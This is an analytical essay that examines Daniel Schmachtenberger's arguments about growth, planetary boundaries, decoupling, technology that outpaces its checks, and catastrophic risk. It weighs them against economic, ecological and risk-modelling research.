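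Substitution has limits, since no crop can grow without phosphorus. The larger problem is that prices work well only at the extraction end of an open loop, where somebody owns the ore and charges for it. Because nobody owns the air, a power station can release carbon dioxide into it without paying unless a government intervenes. Schmachtenberger told Hagens that people keep learning to get energy from things that once seemed useless, such as rock containing uranium, and that they will keep extracting as long as it brings any return. This is the economists' point about substitution, but it also gives cause for worry, because if people never run short of things to dig up and burn, only the waste will limit them.

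### Debt and efficiency as drivers of growth

Everything in the table depends on the growth rate, and Schmachtenberger gave Hagens a financial reason why use would keep rising. Lenders charge interest because they give up what they could have earned with the money. Interest compounds, so the total amount of money has to grow exponentially. Unless the supply of goods grows with it, the currency loses value and the financial system fails. Producing more goods requires more extraction and creates more waste. He calls this need for growth an "embedded growth obligation".

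Charging interest does not by itself oblige an economy to grow. Suppose the farmers of a village owe a lender 100 coins at 5 percent. Each year they pay her 5 coins in interest, and she spends the coins on food they grow. The farmers have their 5 coins back, the debt is still 100, and the village can go on like this forever with the same harvest. If she lends the 5 coins out again instead, the debt grows by 5 percent a year and passes 1,100 coins within 50 years. The debt in this village grows only when the lender saves her interest instead of spending it.

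Jackson and Victor (2015), in *Does Credit Create a 'Growth Imperative'?*, used a model of a whole economy to test whether lending at interest makes growth necessary. In the model, every payment by one sector is a receipt for another, and banks create money by lending at interest. The economy could stay the same size indefinitely, or stop growing without crashing. The economist Mathias Binswanger had reached the opposite conclusion in 2009, using a model in which banks keep part of their profits as capital. That money drops out of circulation, so firms as a group make losses unless lending keeps growing. The two results are compatible because they depend on what banks and savers do with the interest. They suggest that the need for growth comes from particular financial arrangements, which people could change, rather than from interest itself.

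The other steps are weak too. A currency can lose value slowly without disaster, and many central banks aim for 2 percent annual inflation. Hagens has a better version of the worry, about existing debts. People took out mortgages and governments promised pensions in the expectation of growth, and he fears a scramble when borrowers can no longer pay. A model in which growth slows smoothly does not rule that out. But even without debt, countries would still want to outgrow their rivals, as Schmachtenberger stresses. If this rivalry is the main reason growth continues, the second cause is partly a consequence of the first.

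Efficiency is the other driver. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal by making steam worth using for more things. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Schmachtenberger told Rutt that when people become 20 percent more efficient with energy, new uses become profitable and total consumption rises instead of falling by 20 percent. Computing is a current example. Chips have become more energy-efficient, but data centres, many of them now for AI, still use more electricity than before.

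This effect, the rebound, can be measured as the share of the expected saving that fails to appear. If an improvement should cut energy use from 100 units to 80, a 30 percent rebound means that use falls only to 86, and a 100 percent rebound means that it stays at 100. The Jevons paradox, in the strict sense, holds only when the rebound exceeds 100 percent.

In *The Rebound Effect*, a 2007 review for the UK Energy Research Centre, Steve Sorrell estimated that the direct rebound for household heating, cooling and driving in rich countries is generally less than 30 percent. That figure leaves out the energy used when people spend the money they save, and the growth that cheaper energy services allow elsewhere. In *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (2021), Brockway and colleagues reviewed 33 studies that tried to include these effects, and concluded that the rebound may take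 away more than half of the expected energy savings.

Berner and colleagues (2022), in *Do energy efficiency improvements reduce energy use?*, found the largest rebound effects, between 78 and 101 percent after two years. They used data on energy use, prices and output from the United States and four European countries, and treated falls in energy use that were not explained by prices or output as efficiency gains. Because they inferred these gains rather than observing them, they could have counted other changes as efficiency.

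Studies therefore do not usually find that energy use rises above its starting point. The evidence better supports Schmachtenberger's practical conclusion, that efficiency alone will not reduce total use very far, than the paradox he bases it on. He also told Hagens that the remedy is a legal upper limit. Under a binding cap on emissions or logging, efficiency lets people do more but cannot raise the total above the limit.

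### Planetary boundaries and the Limits to Growth model

The most prominent measurements of the natural systems that growth depends on come from research on planetary boundaries. The researchers identify nine processes that keep the planet stable, choose one or two measurable indicators for each, and set a boundary beyond which they judge the risk to be rising. Their baseline is the Holocene, the roughly 11,700 years of fairly steady climate in which people developed farming and cities.

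The newest assessment, *Planetary Health Check 2026* by Caesar, Rockström and others (2026), uses 13 indicators and finds seven of the nine planetary boundaries breached, according to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*. Four are in the high-risk zone: climate change, the loss of living nature, the flows of nitrogen and phosphorus, and "novel entities", which are synthetic chemicals, plastics and other substances new to nature. Land use, fresh water and ocean acidity are in a zone of increasing risk. Only the ozone layer and airborne particles remain within their boundaries, and Common Dreams' *‘The Diagnosis Is Unambiguous’* (2026) adds that only these two have improved over the past decade. Co-author Johan Rockström, who directs the Potsdam institute behind the assessment, said pressure on the other seven is at its highest recorded level.

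Six of the nine boundaries deal with what people release into the air, water and soil, and the other three with living systems and the land and water they need. None concerns a shortage of metal or fuel. If the assessment is right, the economy is reaching limits where Schmachtenberger's argument is strongest, in the unpriced release of waste and in the systems that repair themselves.

A breached boundary is not a cliff, however. The 2025 assessment put carbon dioxide at 423 parts per million, according to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold*. The boundary is 350, and the high-risk zone for that indicator begins at 450. Researchers chose such figures with caution in mind, and nothing sudden happens at either of them. (Climate change counts as high-risk because its other indicator, the extra heat that human activity traps, is already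 far past its own limit.)

The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours technological solutions, went further in a 2012 review. It argued that six of the nine processes, including land use, fresh water and the loss of species, have no known global tipping point, and that the harm is therefore real but mostly regional. The number of breached boundaries rose from three in 2009 to seven in 2025, partly because researchers had not yet quantified every boundary in 2009, so the count also exaggerates the speed of decline.

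Measurements of this kind show the planet's current state, but people need a model to project its future. The best known is World3, from the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. It links population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources. In its standard run, industry has to spend more of its capital on obtaining resources as they run down. Eventually, too little capital is left to replace worn-out machines, so industrial output falls, followed by food production and population.

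Nebel and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted 35 of the model's parameters to fit the historical data as closely as possible. The recalibrated model still shows overshoot and collapse, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later. They warn against reading much into the curves after the peaks, because a society in decline would reorganize and the model's equations would no longer apply.

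A good fit to past data is also limited evidence for a model's forecast, because models can agree about past growth and disagree about the future. Gaya Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, compared World3's scenarios with data and found that two of them fitted about equally well. One ends in a steep collapse, while the other assumes rapid technical progress and ends in a much gentler decline. Earth4All, a newer model that one of the 1972 authors helped to build, shows no single global collapse this century even if policies stay much as they are, though it shows rising social tension.

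Bertolami and Elísio (2025), in *Towards a theory of coupled sociopolitical events-planetary boundaries*, connect the nine planetary boundaries to nine kinds of social pressure, such as economic growth and war, through a table of numbers between −1 and 1. The growth their model predicts depends heavily on its assumptions. If a harmful pressure grows exponentially, damage to the boundaries does too. If damage instead follows an S-shaped curve that levels off, the pressures grow only with the square of time. The model has no measured values for the social pressures, so it can't be used to determine which case is ours.

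### Whether growth can shed its materials

Decoupling is the main alternative to collapse or an end to growth. It is relative when emissions or material use grow more slowly than the economy, and absolute when they fall while the economy grows. If output grows by 2 percent a year and emissions per unit of output fall by 1.5 percent, emissions still rise by about half a percent. Absolute decoupling requires emissions per unit of output to fall faster than output rises.

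Hagens thinks very little decoupling has happened. He told Schmachtenberger that GDP is about 99 percent correlated with energy use and about 100 percent with material use. But two quantities that grow steadily will correlate almost perfectly even if one grows twice as fast. Over 50 years, a series growing at 3 percent a year and one growing at 1.5 percent have a correlation above 0.99, even though the ratio of the slower series to the faster one falls by about half.

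The notes to an earlier episode of The Great Simplification make the stronger claim that energy use grew by 99 percent for every 100 percent of growth in GDP over the past 50 years. That figure is too high, because world output grew roughly fourfold between the early 1970s and 2019, while energy use grew less than threefold. Material extraction rose from about 30 billion tonnes in 1970 to 107 billion in 2024, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Global Resources Outlook 2024*. For the world as a whole, the decoupling is only relative, meaning that energy and material use have grown more slowly than GDP but have still grown.

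Some countries have cut their carbon emissions while their economies grew. Schmachtenberger objects that a rich country can appear to pollute less by importing goods whose production pollutes somewhere else. Hagens estimated that the average American uses fossil fuels equal to 57 barrels of oil a year domestically and another 17 through imports. Vogel and Hickel (2023), in *Is green growth happening?*, account for this by counting the emissions from producing everything a country consumes, including imports. By this measure, 11 of 36 high-income countries cut emissions while growing between 2013 and 2019.

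This disproves the claim that growth must always raise emissions, but the cuts were slow. At those rates, the 11 countries would need more than 220 years on average to reduce their emissions by 95 percent. By then they would have emitted 27 times their fair share of what the world can emit for an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5 °C. Vogel and Hickel calculate that share by dividing the remaining emissions equally per person, which is a moral judgement. The projection also assumes that past rates will continue for two centuries, which they may not. In 2020, Haberl and colleagues reviewed 835 studies and also found that absolute decoupling was rare and far too slow for climate targets.

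The *Global Carbon Budget 2025*, by Friedlingstein and colleagues, counts 35 countries whose fossil emissions fell over the past decade while their economies grew, about twice as many as in the decade before. These figures include only emissions within each country's borders, so some of the improvement may come from importing goods instead of making them. Global fossil emissions still reached a record high in 2025.

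Every industry needs energy, as Schmachtenberger points out, but an economy can produce it without fossil fuels. Carbon emissions per unit of output can therefore fall to zero, unlike material use, and growth then no longer raises emissions. Hagens replies with a phrase he credits to the researcher Olivia Lazard, that in decoupling from carbon we will recouple to materials. Wind turbines and batteries do need a great deal of metal, but Nijnens and colleagues (2023) argue in *Joule* that an energy system built on them would need much less mining than the present one, which digs up billions of tonnes of coal every year. People can also recycle the copper in a turbine, unlike burnt coal.

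The most optimistic answer is that growth could come from products that use little material, such as software. Schmachtenberger accepts that software needs less energy and material per dollar of value, but expects its growth to level off because people have only so many hours of attention. He also argues that software for industry mostly makes extraction more efficient, so the Jevons paradox applies again. If material use stayed constant and the economy grew by 3 percent a year, each tonne of material would have to yield 19 times as much value after a century and nearly 7 trillion times as much after a thousand years. He is therefore almost certainly right that growth cannot continue forever, though it is much less clear that he is right about the next hundred years.

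Closing the loops would also cost money. Hagens thinks most industries would be unprofitable if they paid for all the damage they do. In *Natural Capital at Risk* (2013), the consultancy Trucost estimated the unpriced environmental costs of farming, mining, energy and basic processing at 7.3 trillion dollars for 2009, or 13 percent of world output. For South American cattle ranching, the cost was many times the industry's revenue. Some industries would have to shrink or disappear, but the world economy as a whole could pay a bill of 13 percent over time, if governments could agree on how to share it.

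### Collapse or extinction

Growth that uses up what it depends on could ruin many societies without killing everyone. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, David Manheim (2020) asks whether fragility could be an existential risk in its own right. He argues that people overlook dangers from many interacting failures because a single pandemic or war is much easier to picture. He hypothesizes that a certain kind of complexity makes civilization fragile, and that technological development may inevitably lead to that condition. This is close to Schmachtenberger's second cause, but Manheim presents it as a possibility and sets out the conditions under which it would be true.

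Fragility would be an existential risk only if it led to a global collapse from which the survivors could not recover. A global collapse is conceivable, since most people depend on strangers for food, water and power. It is much harder to show that the collapse would be permanent. If it killed 99 percent of humanity, about 80 million people would remain, far more than were alive when farming began. They would lack the easily mined coal and ore that earlier generations used up, but they would have libraries and enormous amounts of refined metal in the ruins.

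Damage to the living world is the more serious obstacle. People took up farming only in the steady climate of the Holocene, which is why the planetary boundaries use that period as their baseline. Survivors on a much hotter planet with poor soils might never build more than scattered settlements. By the definition used here, that would be an existential catastrophe even without extinction. But people lived through ice ages as foragers, and no assessment of the boundaries has shown that farming would become impossible everywhere.

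Schmachtenberger told Hagens that long before environmental damage made the planet uninhabitable, extreme weather would drive large numbers of people from their homes, and the resulting pressure on resources could lead to wars and break the supply chains everyone relies on. Such a breakdown would be catastrophic, but many regions could recover from it. The risk of extinction would depend mainly on which weapons the warring states had and whether they used them.

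## Technology that multiplies power faster than it can be checked

Schmachtenberger's argument about technology starts from the fact that people can redesign a weapon within a few years and make thousands of copies, while a lion cannot redesign its jaws. He credits much of this argument to the philosopher Forrest Landry.

### The argument from evolution

On The Jim Rutt Show, Schmachtenberger explained the argument with lions and gazelles. Mutations arise at similar rates across an ecosystem, so lions do not get a long run of improvements while gazelles get none. If some lions become a little faster, they catch the slowest gazelles, the fastest gazelles leave more young, and the next generation is faster too. A lion may kill a gazelle it meets, but both species last because neither gets far ahead of the other.

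People can improve tools much faster than useful mutations arise, because a person who understands why one stone cuts better than another can make a sharper one on purpose and show others how. One species can therefore become more powerful while its prey stay the same. Schmachtenberger compares this to lions suddenly becoming a thousand times faster, eating every gazelle and then dying out themselves. He sees a similar imbalance among people. The strongest lion is at most about twice as strong as an average one, but a president with nuclear weapons can kill vastly more people than an ordinary citizen can.

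Biologists describe predators and prey in similar terms. *Arms Races between and within Species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) gives one reason why prey often stay ahead. A rabbit that loses the race dies, while a fox that loses only misses a meal, so natural selection acts more strongly on the rabbit. Still, the balance can fail even when neither side uses tools.

More than two billion years ago, some microbes evolved the ability to split water and release oxygen, which was probably poisonous to many of the organisms then alive. The fossil record is too thin to show how many died out. Mutation had given one group of organisms a power that the rest could not match, and its waste permanently changed the planet's atmosphere. The mass extinction at the end of the Permian period, about 252 million years ago, killed most marine species, but it is a weaker objection because volcanic eruptions probably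 caused it, and a balance of power between species does not protect them from volcanoes.

Invasive species are a better test. Brown tree snakes reached Guam by accident after the Second World War, probably in military cargo, and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds, which had evolved without such a predator. People transported the snakes, but the snakes needed no tools to do the damage. Schmachtenberger's reasoning therefore seems right if it is broadened to cover any power that grows faster than its surroundings can adapt, whether that power comes from design or another source.

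Once the birds were gone, however, the snakes survived by eating lizards and other prey. A predator with a varied diet can ruin much of an ecosystem and survive, and no predator has a more varied diet than people. Most species that people introduce to new places die out or do little harm, so a sudden mismatch is dangerous but not always ruinous.

The argument explains people's power over other species better than it explains war. Schmachtenberger says that rivals soon copy any new weapon, and copying restores the balance between them, much as mutation does between gazelles and their predators. Two nuclear-armed states may be as evenly matched as two archers, but they are more dangerous because they can destroy more, including people and places outside their quarrel.

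### Technologies that become compulsory

In the 2023 conversation on organism.earth, Schmachtenberger added that people may have no real choice about adopting a technology once their rivals have it. He illustrated this with the plough, in what he called a thought experiment rather than history. To plough, people had to castrate a bull and drive it with a whip. Some peoples who hunted buffalo and believed in the animal's spirit refused to do this. Neighbours who did would have grown more food, raised more children and survived more bad years, until they could defeat the others in any conflict. He concluded that a technology that gives this kind of advantage "becomes obligate".

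The Mongols fit the example poorly. Schmachtenberger often cites Genghis Khan as a destroyer of gentler cultures, but the Mongols were herders who ploughed little and still conquered some of the most productive farmland in the world. Their cavalry made up for their lack of grain. Schmachtenberger allows for such cases by saying that a group needs either the technology or something comparable, which makes his claim more plausible but weaker. It now says only that rivals have to keep up in power, and they may have several ways to do so.

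Some societies have refused a powerful technology for a long time. Japan's rulers tightly restricted firearms from the seventeenth century and faced no serious foreign attack for some 200 years. After American warships arrived in 1853, the country rearmed within a few decades. This fits Schmachtenberger's account, since the restriction lasted only as long as the isolation. Nuclear weapons fit it less well. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, yet only nine have them today. Many others could have built them but relied on an ally's protection or decided that a bomb would make them less safe.

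People can also adopt a technology and limit its use. In the 2024 conversation on progress on The Great Simplification, Schmachtenberger said that peoples of the Pacific Northwest had rules that when they got better fish hooks and longer lines, they should spend less time fishing instead of catching more fish. He interprets the Sabbath similarly, as a law that kept people out of a multipolar trap by forbidding everyone, on pain of death, to work seven days a week. Both rules worked among people who could enforce them on one another, but they would not have stopped an outsider who fished or worked every day and used the proceeds to raise an army.

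### When many people can do great harm

Schmachtenberger worries most about powers that individuals and small groups could acquire. He told Rutt that a cancer cell affects only the cells near it, which gives the body time to kill it. A person with modern technology, however, can affect the whole world at once. His example is someone with a weapon based on a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a population because offspring inherit it more often than usual. Police could not safely arrest him if the weapon would go off when he died.

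Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best-known account of this danger. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He hypothesizes that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes by individuals, the world cannot reliably solve its coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would welcome mass destruction.

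Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Such a risk is catastrophic but not necessarily existential. He distinguishes four ways it could happen.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "surprising strangelets" | A technology has a hidden danger, and its inventors cause the disaster by accident | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth |
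| 1, "easy nukes" | Mass destruction becomes so easy that some individual or small group carries it out | A nuclear bomb made from metal, glass and an electric current |
| 2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful actors can cause devastation and have a strong incentive to do so | Two states that could each disarm the other by attacking first |
| 2b, "worse global warming" | Very many people each gain by doing slight damage | A climate much more sensitive to carbon dioxide than ours |

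The last two are multipolar traps or close relatives of them, but "easy nukes" requires no competition. In *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet* (Aeon, 2021), Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe argue that some fraction of humanity will want to commit any given destructive act, out of hatred, delusion or a wish for revenge, and that somebody will do it if the means are easy enough.

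The risk of catastrophe rises with the number of actors able to cause one. If each of n actors has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Actors able to cause a catastrophe | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
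| 10,000,000 | over 99.99% |

Nobody in the table has become more malicious or more careless. The risk rises only because more people have the means.

The formula assumes that the actors decide independently, and the result depends heavily on this. Suppose instead that the danger comes only in the one year in a thousand when some doctrine of mass murder takes hold, and that each actor's chance in that year rises to one in a thousand. Each actor's average chance is still one in a million a year, but the yearly risk from a million actors falls from 63 percent to 0.1 percent, because in nearly all years nobody tries.

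The formula also assumes that all actors are equally capable. If 100 governments each have the one-in-a-million chance, and the other 999,900 actors are private groups a hundred times less likely to succeed, the yearly risk is about 1 percent. The formula leaves out defence as well. If defences stop 99 of every 100 attempts, the risk from a million equal actors also falls to about 1 percent. With ten times as many actors, defences would have to stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts to keep the risk at that level.

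Bostrom thinks that stabilizing a vulnerable world would take far stronger preventive policing and global governance. Schmachtenberger told Rutt that a state which watched everyone could prevent such attacks for a time, but would stifle invention and fall behind its rivals. He would prefer communities small enough for people to notice when someone is in trouble and take care of them. He remarked that neighbours of mass shooters often say the man kept to himself. Such communities might well prevent many attacks, but a single failure anywhere could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

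### Whether defence keeps up

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that he had not yet seen a data series showing this trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs or computer hacking. That was before researchers began measuring how much AI systems could help attackers in biology and cyber security, but the historical record still supports him. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had ample money and trained scientists, sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo but made nobody seriously ill because it had used a harmless vaccine strain.

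However, a record of past attacks can miss a capability that nobody has yet used. In 2018 a Canadian-led team reported that it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. The work cost about 100,000 dollars. The team members were experienced virologists, so their success does not mean that amateurs could do the same, but a project like this would have been far harder a generation earlier.

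The effect of more powerful technology also depends on whether it helps attackers or defenders more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled land invasions and cyber attacks. In their models, growing investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later. A small army cannot guard a long border, so larger forces on both sides may help an invader break through a gap. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border, the gaps disappear.

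Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender are equally good at finding them. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, and the attacker needs only one that the defender has missed. If each side has a 1 percent chance of finding any given flaw, the attacker gets in about 10 percent of the time. If each has a 50 percent chance, the attacker gets in 94 percent of the time. If each has a 99 percent chance, the figure falls back to about 10 percent.

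Better tools for everyone can therefore make the world more dangerous for a while and then safer, as long as the number of flaws is limited and defenders can repair them. Software may meet these conditions. Biology meets them less well, because people cannot patch their bodies like software, and a new vaccine takes months to reach everyone. With nuclear missiles, both sides kept building, but neither side's cities ever became safe.

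Schmachtenberger also assumes that technology grows exponentially, but only some technologies do. The cost of reading a human genome fell from about 100 million dollars in 2001 to under 1,000 by 2022. Computing and solar panels have also become cheaper over decades. But the most powerful bomb ever tested, a Soviet hydrogen bomb of about 50 megatons, exploded in 1961, and airliners fly no faster now than they did then.

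A weapon may not get exponentially cheaper even if one of its ingredients does. If DNA makes up a fifth of the cost of producing a dangerous germ, free DNA lowers the total by only a fifth, and the rest still goes on equipment and on skills that take years to learn. "Exponential technology" describes information, which people can copy for almost nothing, much better than materials and practical skill, so the spread of dangerous knowledge is a more serious worry than the growth of explosive power.

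### Solutions that harm what they do not measure

The third cause that Schmachtenberger named in 2019 starts from the claim that destroying is easier than building. Very few of the countless ways to arrange bricks make a house, so a random shove is much more likely to turn a house into rubble than rubble into a house. Rutt connected this to the second law of thermodynamics, under which disorder in an isolated system tends to increase.

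The claim is much less convincing for things that reproduce. Farmers have fought rats and weeds for thousands of years, and both still thrive. Eradicating smallpox took an intensive worldwide campaign of more than ten years. People also reproduce and live on every continent, so killing everyone would be far harder than destroying power stations. The ease of breaking things is a better reason to expect catastrophes than to expect extinction.

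The rest of the third cause concerns well-meant solutions that create larger problems. Schmachtenberger argues that a solution has to be larger or faster than the problem to overcome it, but its designers try to improve only one or a few measurements and miss its other effects. The internal combustion engine, for example, rid cities of horse manure but also brought climate change, oil spills and wars over oil. In the 2023 conversation, he distinguished first-order effects, which people intend and can measure, from the second- and third-order effects that follow.

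The Consilience Project's *Development in Progress* (2024), which Schmachtenberger helped to write, opens with leaded petrol. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Lead damages the brain, especially in children, and the paper cites an estimate that humanity has lost nearly a billion IQ points to it. The last country to ban leaded petrol for cars did so in 2021.

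Schmachtenberger went further in the 2024 conversation and said that leaded petrol had made people about four times more violent. The evidence supports a smaller effect. *The Lead-Crime Hypothesis* (Higney, Hanley and Moro, 2022) combined the results of earlier studies and estimated that falling lead exposure explained 7 to 28 percent of the decline in US homicide.

Leaded petrol is also a poor example of an unforeseen side effect, because workers who made the additive fell ill and some died in the early 1920s, and doctors warned against selling it. The companies went ahead because they had a patent and a large market, which is a perverse incentive and belongs under rivalry. Midgley's other famous invention, CFCs, is a better example. He developed the first of these chemicals in 1928 as a safe replacement for the poisonous gases then used in refrigerators. Until 1974, nobody suspected that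 they would destroy ozone, and a careful company with no competitors would probably have sold them too.

The Consilience Project's *Part I*, the first half of the same paper, adds the examples of asbestos, the pesticide DDT, the painkiller Vioxx and thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects. It suggests that people usually fail to see the full effects of a new technology, and that most of the world's hardest problems, including the danger of nuclear war, are unintended results of solving other problems. But the people who built the atomic bomb meant it to be an enormously powerful weapon. And a list of disasters cannot show how often solutions go wrong, because it leaves out those that went well, such as chlorinated drinking water and the smallpox vaccine.

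*Most externalities are solved with technology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the opposite generalization, that technology solves most of the harms that markets ignore. In the discussion, a defender of the claim admits that he knows of no systematic analysis. Neither side has tallied the effects of a representative sample of inventions.

Counting would not settle everything, because someone also has to decide which harms outweigh which benefits. The paper's main case is artificial fertilizer, which by common estimates feeds nearly half the people now alive. Calling it a solution that created a worse problem requires weighing those lives against the damage to rivers and seas, and Schmachtenberger does not offer a way to do that.

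### Whether safety is harder to compute than invention

Schmachtenberger described the third cause to Rutt in terms from the theory of computation, which studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the problem. He said that inventing a technology is polynomial, while making sure that it will do no harm in the long run is NP-hard.

A method is polynomial if its number of steps is at most a constant multiple of some fixed power of n, such as n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time, even if finding that evidence takes much longer. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. The obvious methods for many of these problems take about 2ⁿ steps.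 When n = 100, a computer that performs a billion steps a second finishes n³ steps in a thousandth of a second but needs about 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ steps.

Checking whether a machine is safe can be framed as a mathematical problem. Suppose the machine has n switches, and a list of conditions together describes a disaster. Determining whether any setting of the switches meets all the conditions is the satisfiability problem, which Stephen Cook proved in 1971 to be as hard as anything in NP. Looking for hidden dangers is therefore hard in a precise sense.

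Invention is equally hard when described in the same way. If the switches are design choices and the conditions are what the product must do, finding a design that works is also a satisfiability problem. Schmachtenberger's contrast depends on describing invention as a task somebody has already completed and safety as a search through every possibility. A better version of his claim would compare finding a design that works with finding one that stays safe under every setting of the outside conditions. The second task is a search within a search, and computer scientists generally believe it is harder.

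Even then, safety analysis could still be feasible, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases. Chip designers routinely solve satisfiability problems with many thousands of switches when they check circuits for errors. A large number of possibilities also doesn't make a problem hard by itself. A hundred books can be arranged in more orders than there are atoms in the observable universe, yet one person can alphabetize them in an afternoon.

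A real technology also doesn't come with a complete list of the variables that determine its effects. In 1928 no computer, however fast, could have worked out the danger of CFCs from what chemists then knew about the upper atmosphere. Rutt agreed with Schmachtenberger's conclusion, but on the grounds that tiny differences in starting conditions can make a complex system unpredictable. Missing knowledge and sensitivity to starting conditions are real obstacles, but neither has anything to do with NP-hardness. The claim of NP-hardness is an analogy until somebody specifies what the input is, what counts as harm and how the two grow.

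It also fits badly with what Schmachtenberger said five years later, in the 2024 conversation on The Great Simplification. He called the claim that nobody can forecast externalities "gibberish" and accused companies of using it as an excuse. He conceded that nobody can foresee everything, but thought that people could do a million times better than they try to now. He proposes "yellow teaming", in which people assume that a project succeeds and spreads everywhere, and ask what that would do to supply chains, ecosystems and the balance of power. They then keep watching for effects they missed. Red teaming, by contrast, looks for ways a project could fail or come under attack.

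The two statements are compatible if the first is about guaranteeing safety and the second about reducing harm. But the more harm people could have foreseen, the less the third cause explains. If a company could have found a danger but chose not to look, because looking costs money and its competitors would launch first, the cause is again rivalry.

David Collingridge made a similar point without the mathematics in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called Collingridge's dilemma. He discussed leaded petrol, which refineries and engines had been designed around by the time people knew its harm. Schmachtenberger has the same worry about ChatGPT, which gained its first 100 million users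 within about two months, while other companies were already building products on such models.

Collingridge advised people to choose technologies whose faults would show up quickly and cost little to fix, because he did not think better forecasts would solve the problem. His advice is more modest than yellow teaming and probably more reliable, because it works even when forecasts are wrong. Following it would have meant, for instance, building many small power stations instead of a few enormous ones. But it works only if somebody is still able to correct the mistake. Nobody can recall an engineered germ that has spread around the world, so people have to rely on foresight, however poor, or decide not to make the germ.

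## Whether these causes must end in collapse

In the 2018 post on Civilization Emerging, Schmachtenberger writes that a civilization that does not address the generator functions "will inexorably self-terminate". He gives his reasons in pieces, mostly on Future Thinkers and The Jim Rutt Show. Put together, the part about rivalry is a short deductive argument:

1. Rivalry always does some harm, either to the losers or to what everyone shares.
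2. The more power rivals have, the more harm they do.
3. Technology makes power grow exponentially, and nobody can halt it.
4. The world can absorb only a finite amount of harm.
5. Therefore, rivalry will eventually do more harm than the world can absorb.

The argument concerns the total harm from everything rivals do, so showing that people can contain particular weapons, such as drones or engineered germs, would not refute it. It also doesn't depend on anyone being unusually wicked. There are reasons to doubt that all rivalry does harm on balance and that all technology grows exponentially, but suppose all four premises are true.

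### The missing premise

The conclusion still doesn't follow. If each doubling of power adds half as much harm as the one before, harm keeps rising with power, but the total added never exceeds twice what the first doubling added.

The argument needs a further premise, that harm per unit of power does not keep falling as fast as power grows. Write total yearly harm as H(t) = h(t)P(t), where P is power and h is the harm people do with each unit of it. Harm stays below a limit L only if h(t) is always less than L/P(t), so if power grows as P(t) = P₀e^(gt), h must fall at least as fast as e^(−gt). With power growing at 3 percent a year, harm is constant if h falls by 3 percent a year, but doubles about every 70 years if h falls by only 2 percent. If power doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, h would have to halve every two years to keep harm constant.

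Air travel shows that the harms from a growing, competitive industry can either fall or rise. Between 1968 and 1977, about one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a commercial flight. Between 2018 and 2022, it was one in 13.7 million, about 39 times fewer. Passenger numbers grew by much less, so yearly deaths fell, even though airlines competed throughout. Airlines have also roughly halved the energy they use per passenger-kilometre since 1990, but traffic about quadrupled, so their carbon emissions had doubled by 2019. Passengers can avoid an airline that crashes, but the people harmed by its emissions may never have been its customers. This fits Schmachtenberger's view that competition does least to reduce harms to outsiders.

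Damage that accumulates is harder to limit. If nature repairs a fraction r of the accumulated damage each year, a constant yearly harm H eventually leaves a stock of damage equal to H/r. When r is 2 percent, that is 50 years' worth of harm. When r is zero, the damage from even a constant yearly harm eventually passes any limit, so h, the harm per unit of power, has to fall faster than power grows. An economy that weakens living systems also lowers r, so Schmachtenberger's two original causes reinforce each other.

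### Sudden catastrophe

A nuclear war would do most of its harm at once, so here the important quantity is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is λ(t), the chance of surviving to time T is

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ λ(t) dt).

The integral adds up the hazard over the period. For example, in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculates that a hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives an 11 percent chance of catastrophe.

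The table starts from a hazard of 0.2 percent a year. All its figures are illustrative.

| What happens to the hazard | Chance of surviving 200 years | 1,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 1% a year | 28% | practically 0 | 0 |
| Stays constant | 67% | 14% | 0 |
| Falls in proportion to 1/(100 + t) | 80% | 62% | 0 |
| Falls 1% a year | 84% | 82% | 82% |

In the third row, the hazard halves in the first 100 years, halves again over the next 200, and continues to fall toward zero. But it falls too slowly for its integral to stay finite, so a catastrophe is still certain eventually. A lasting chance of survival requires a faster decline.

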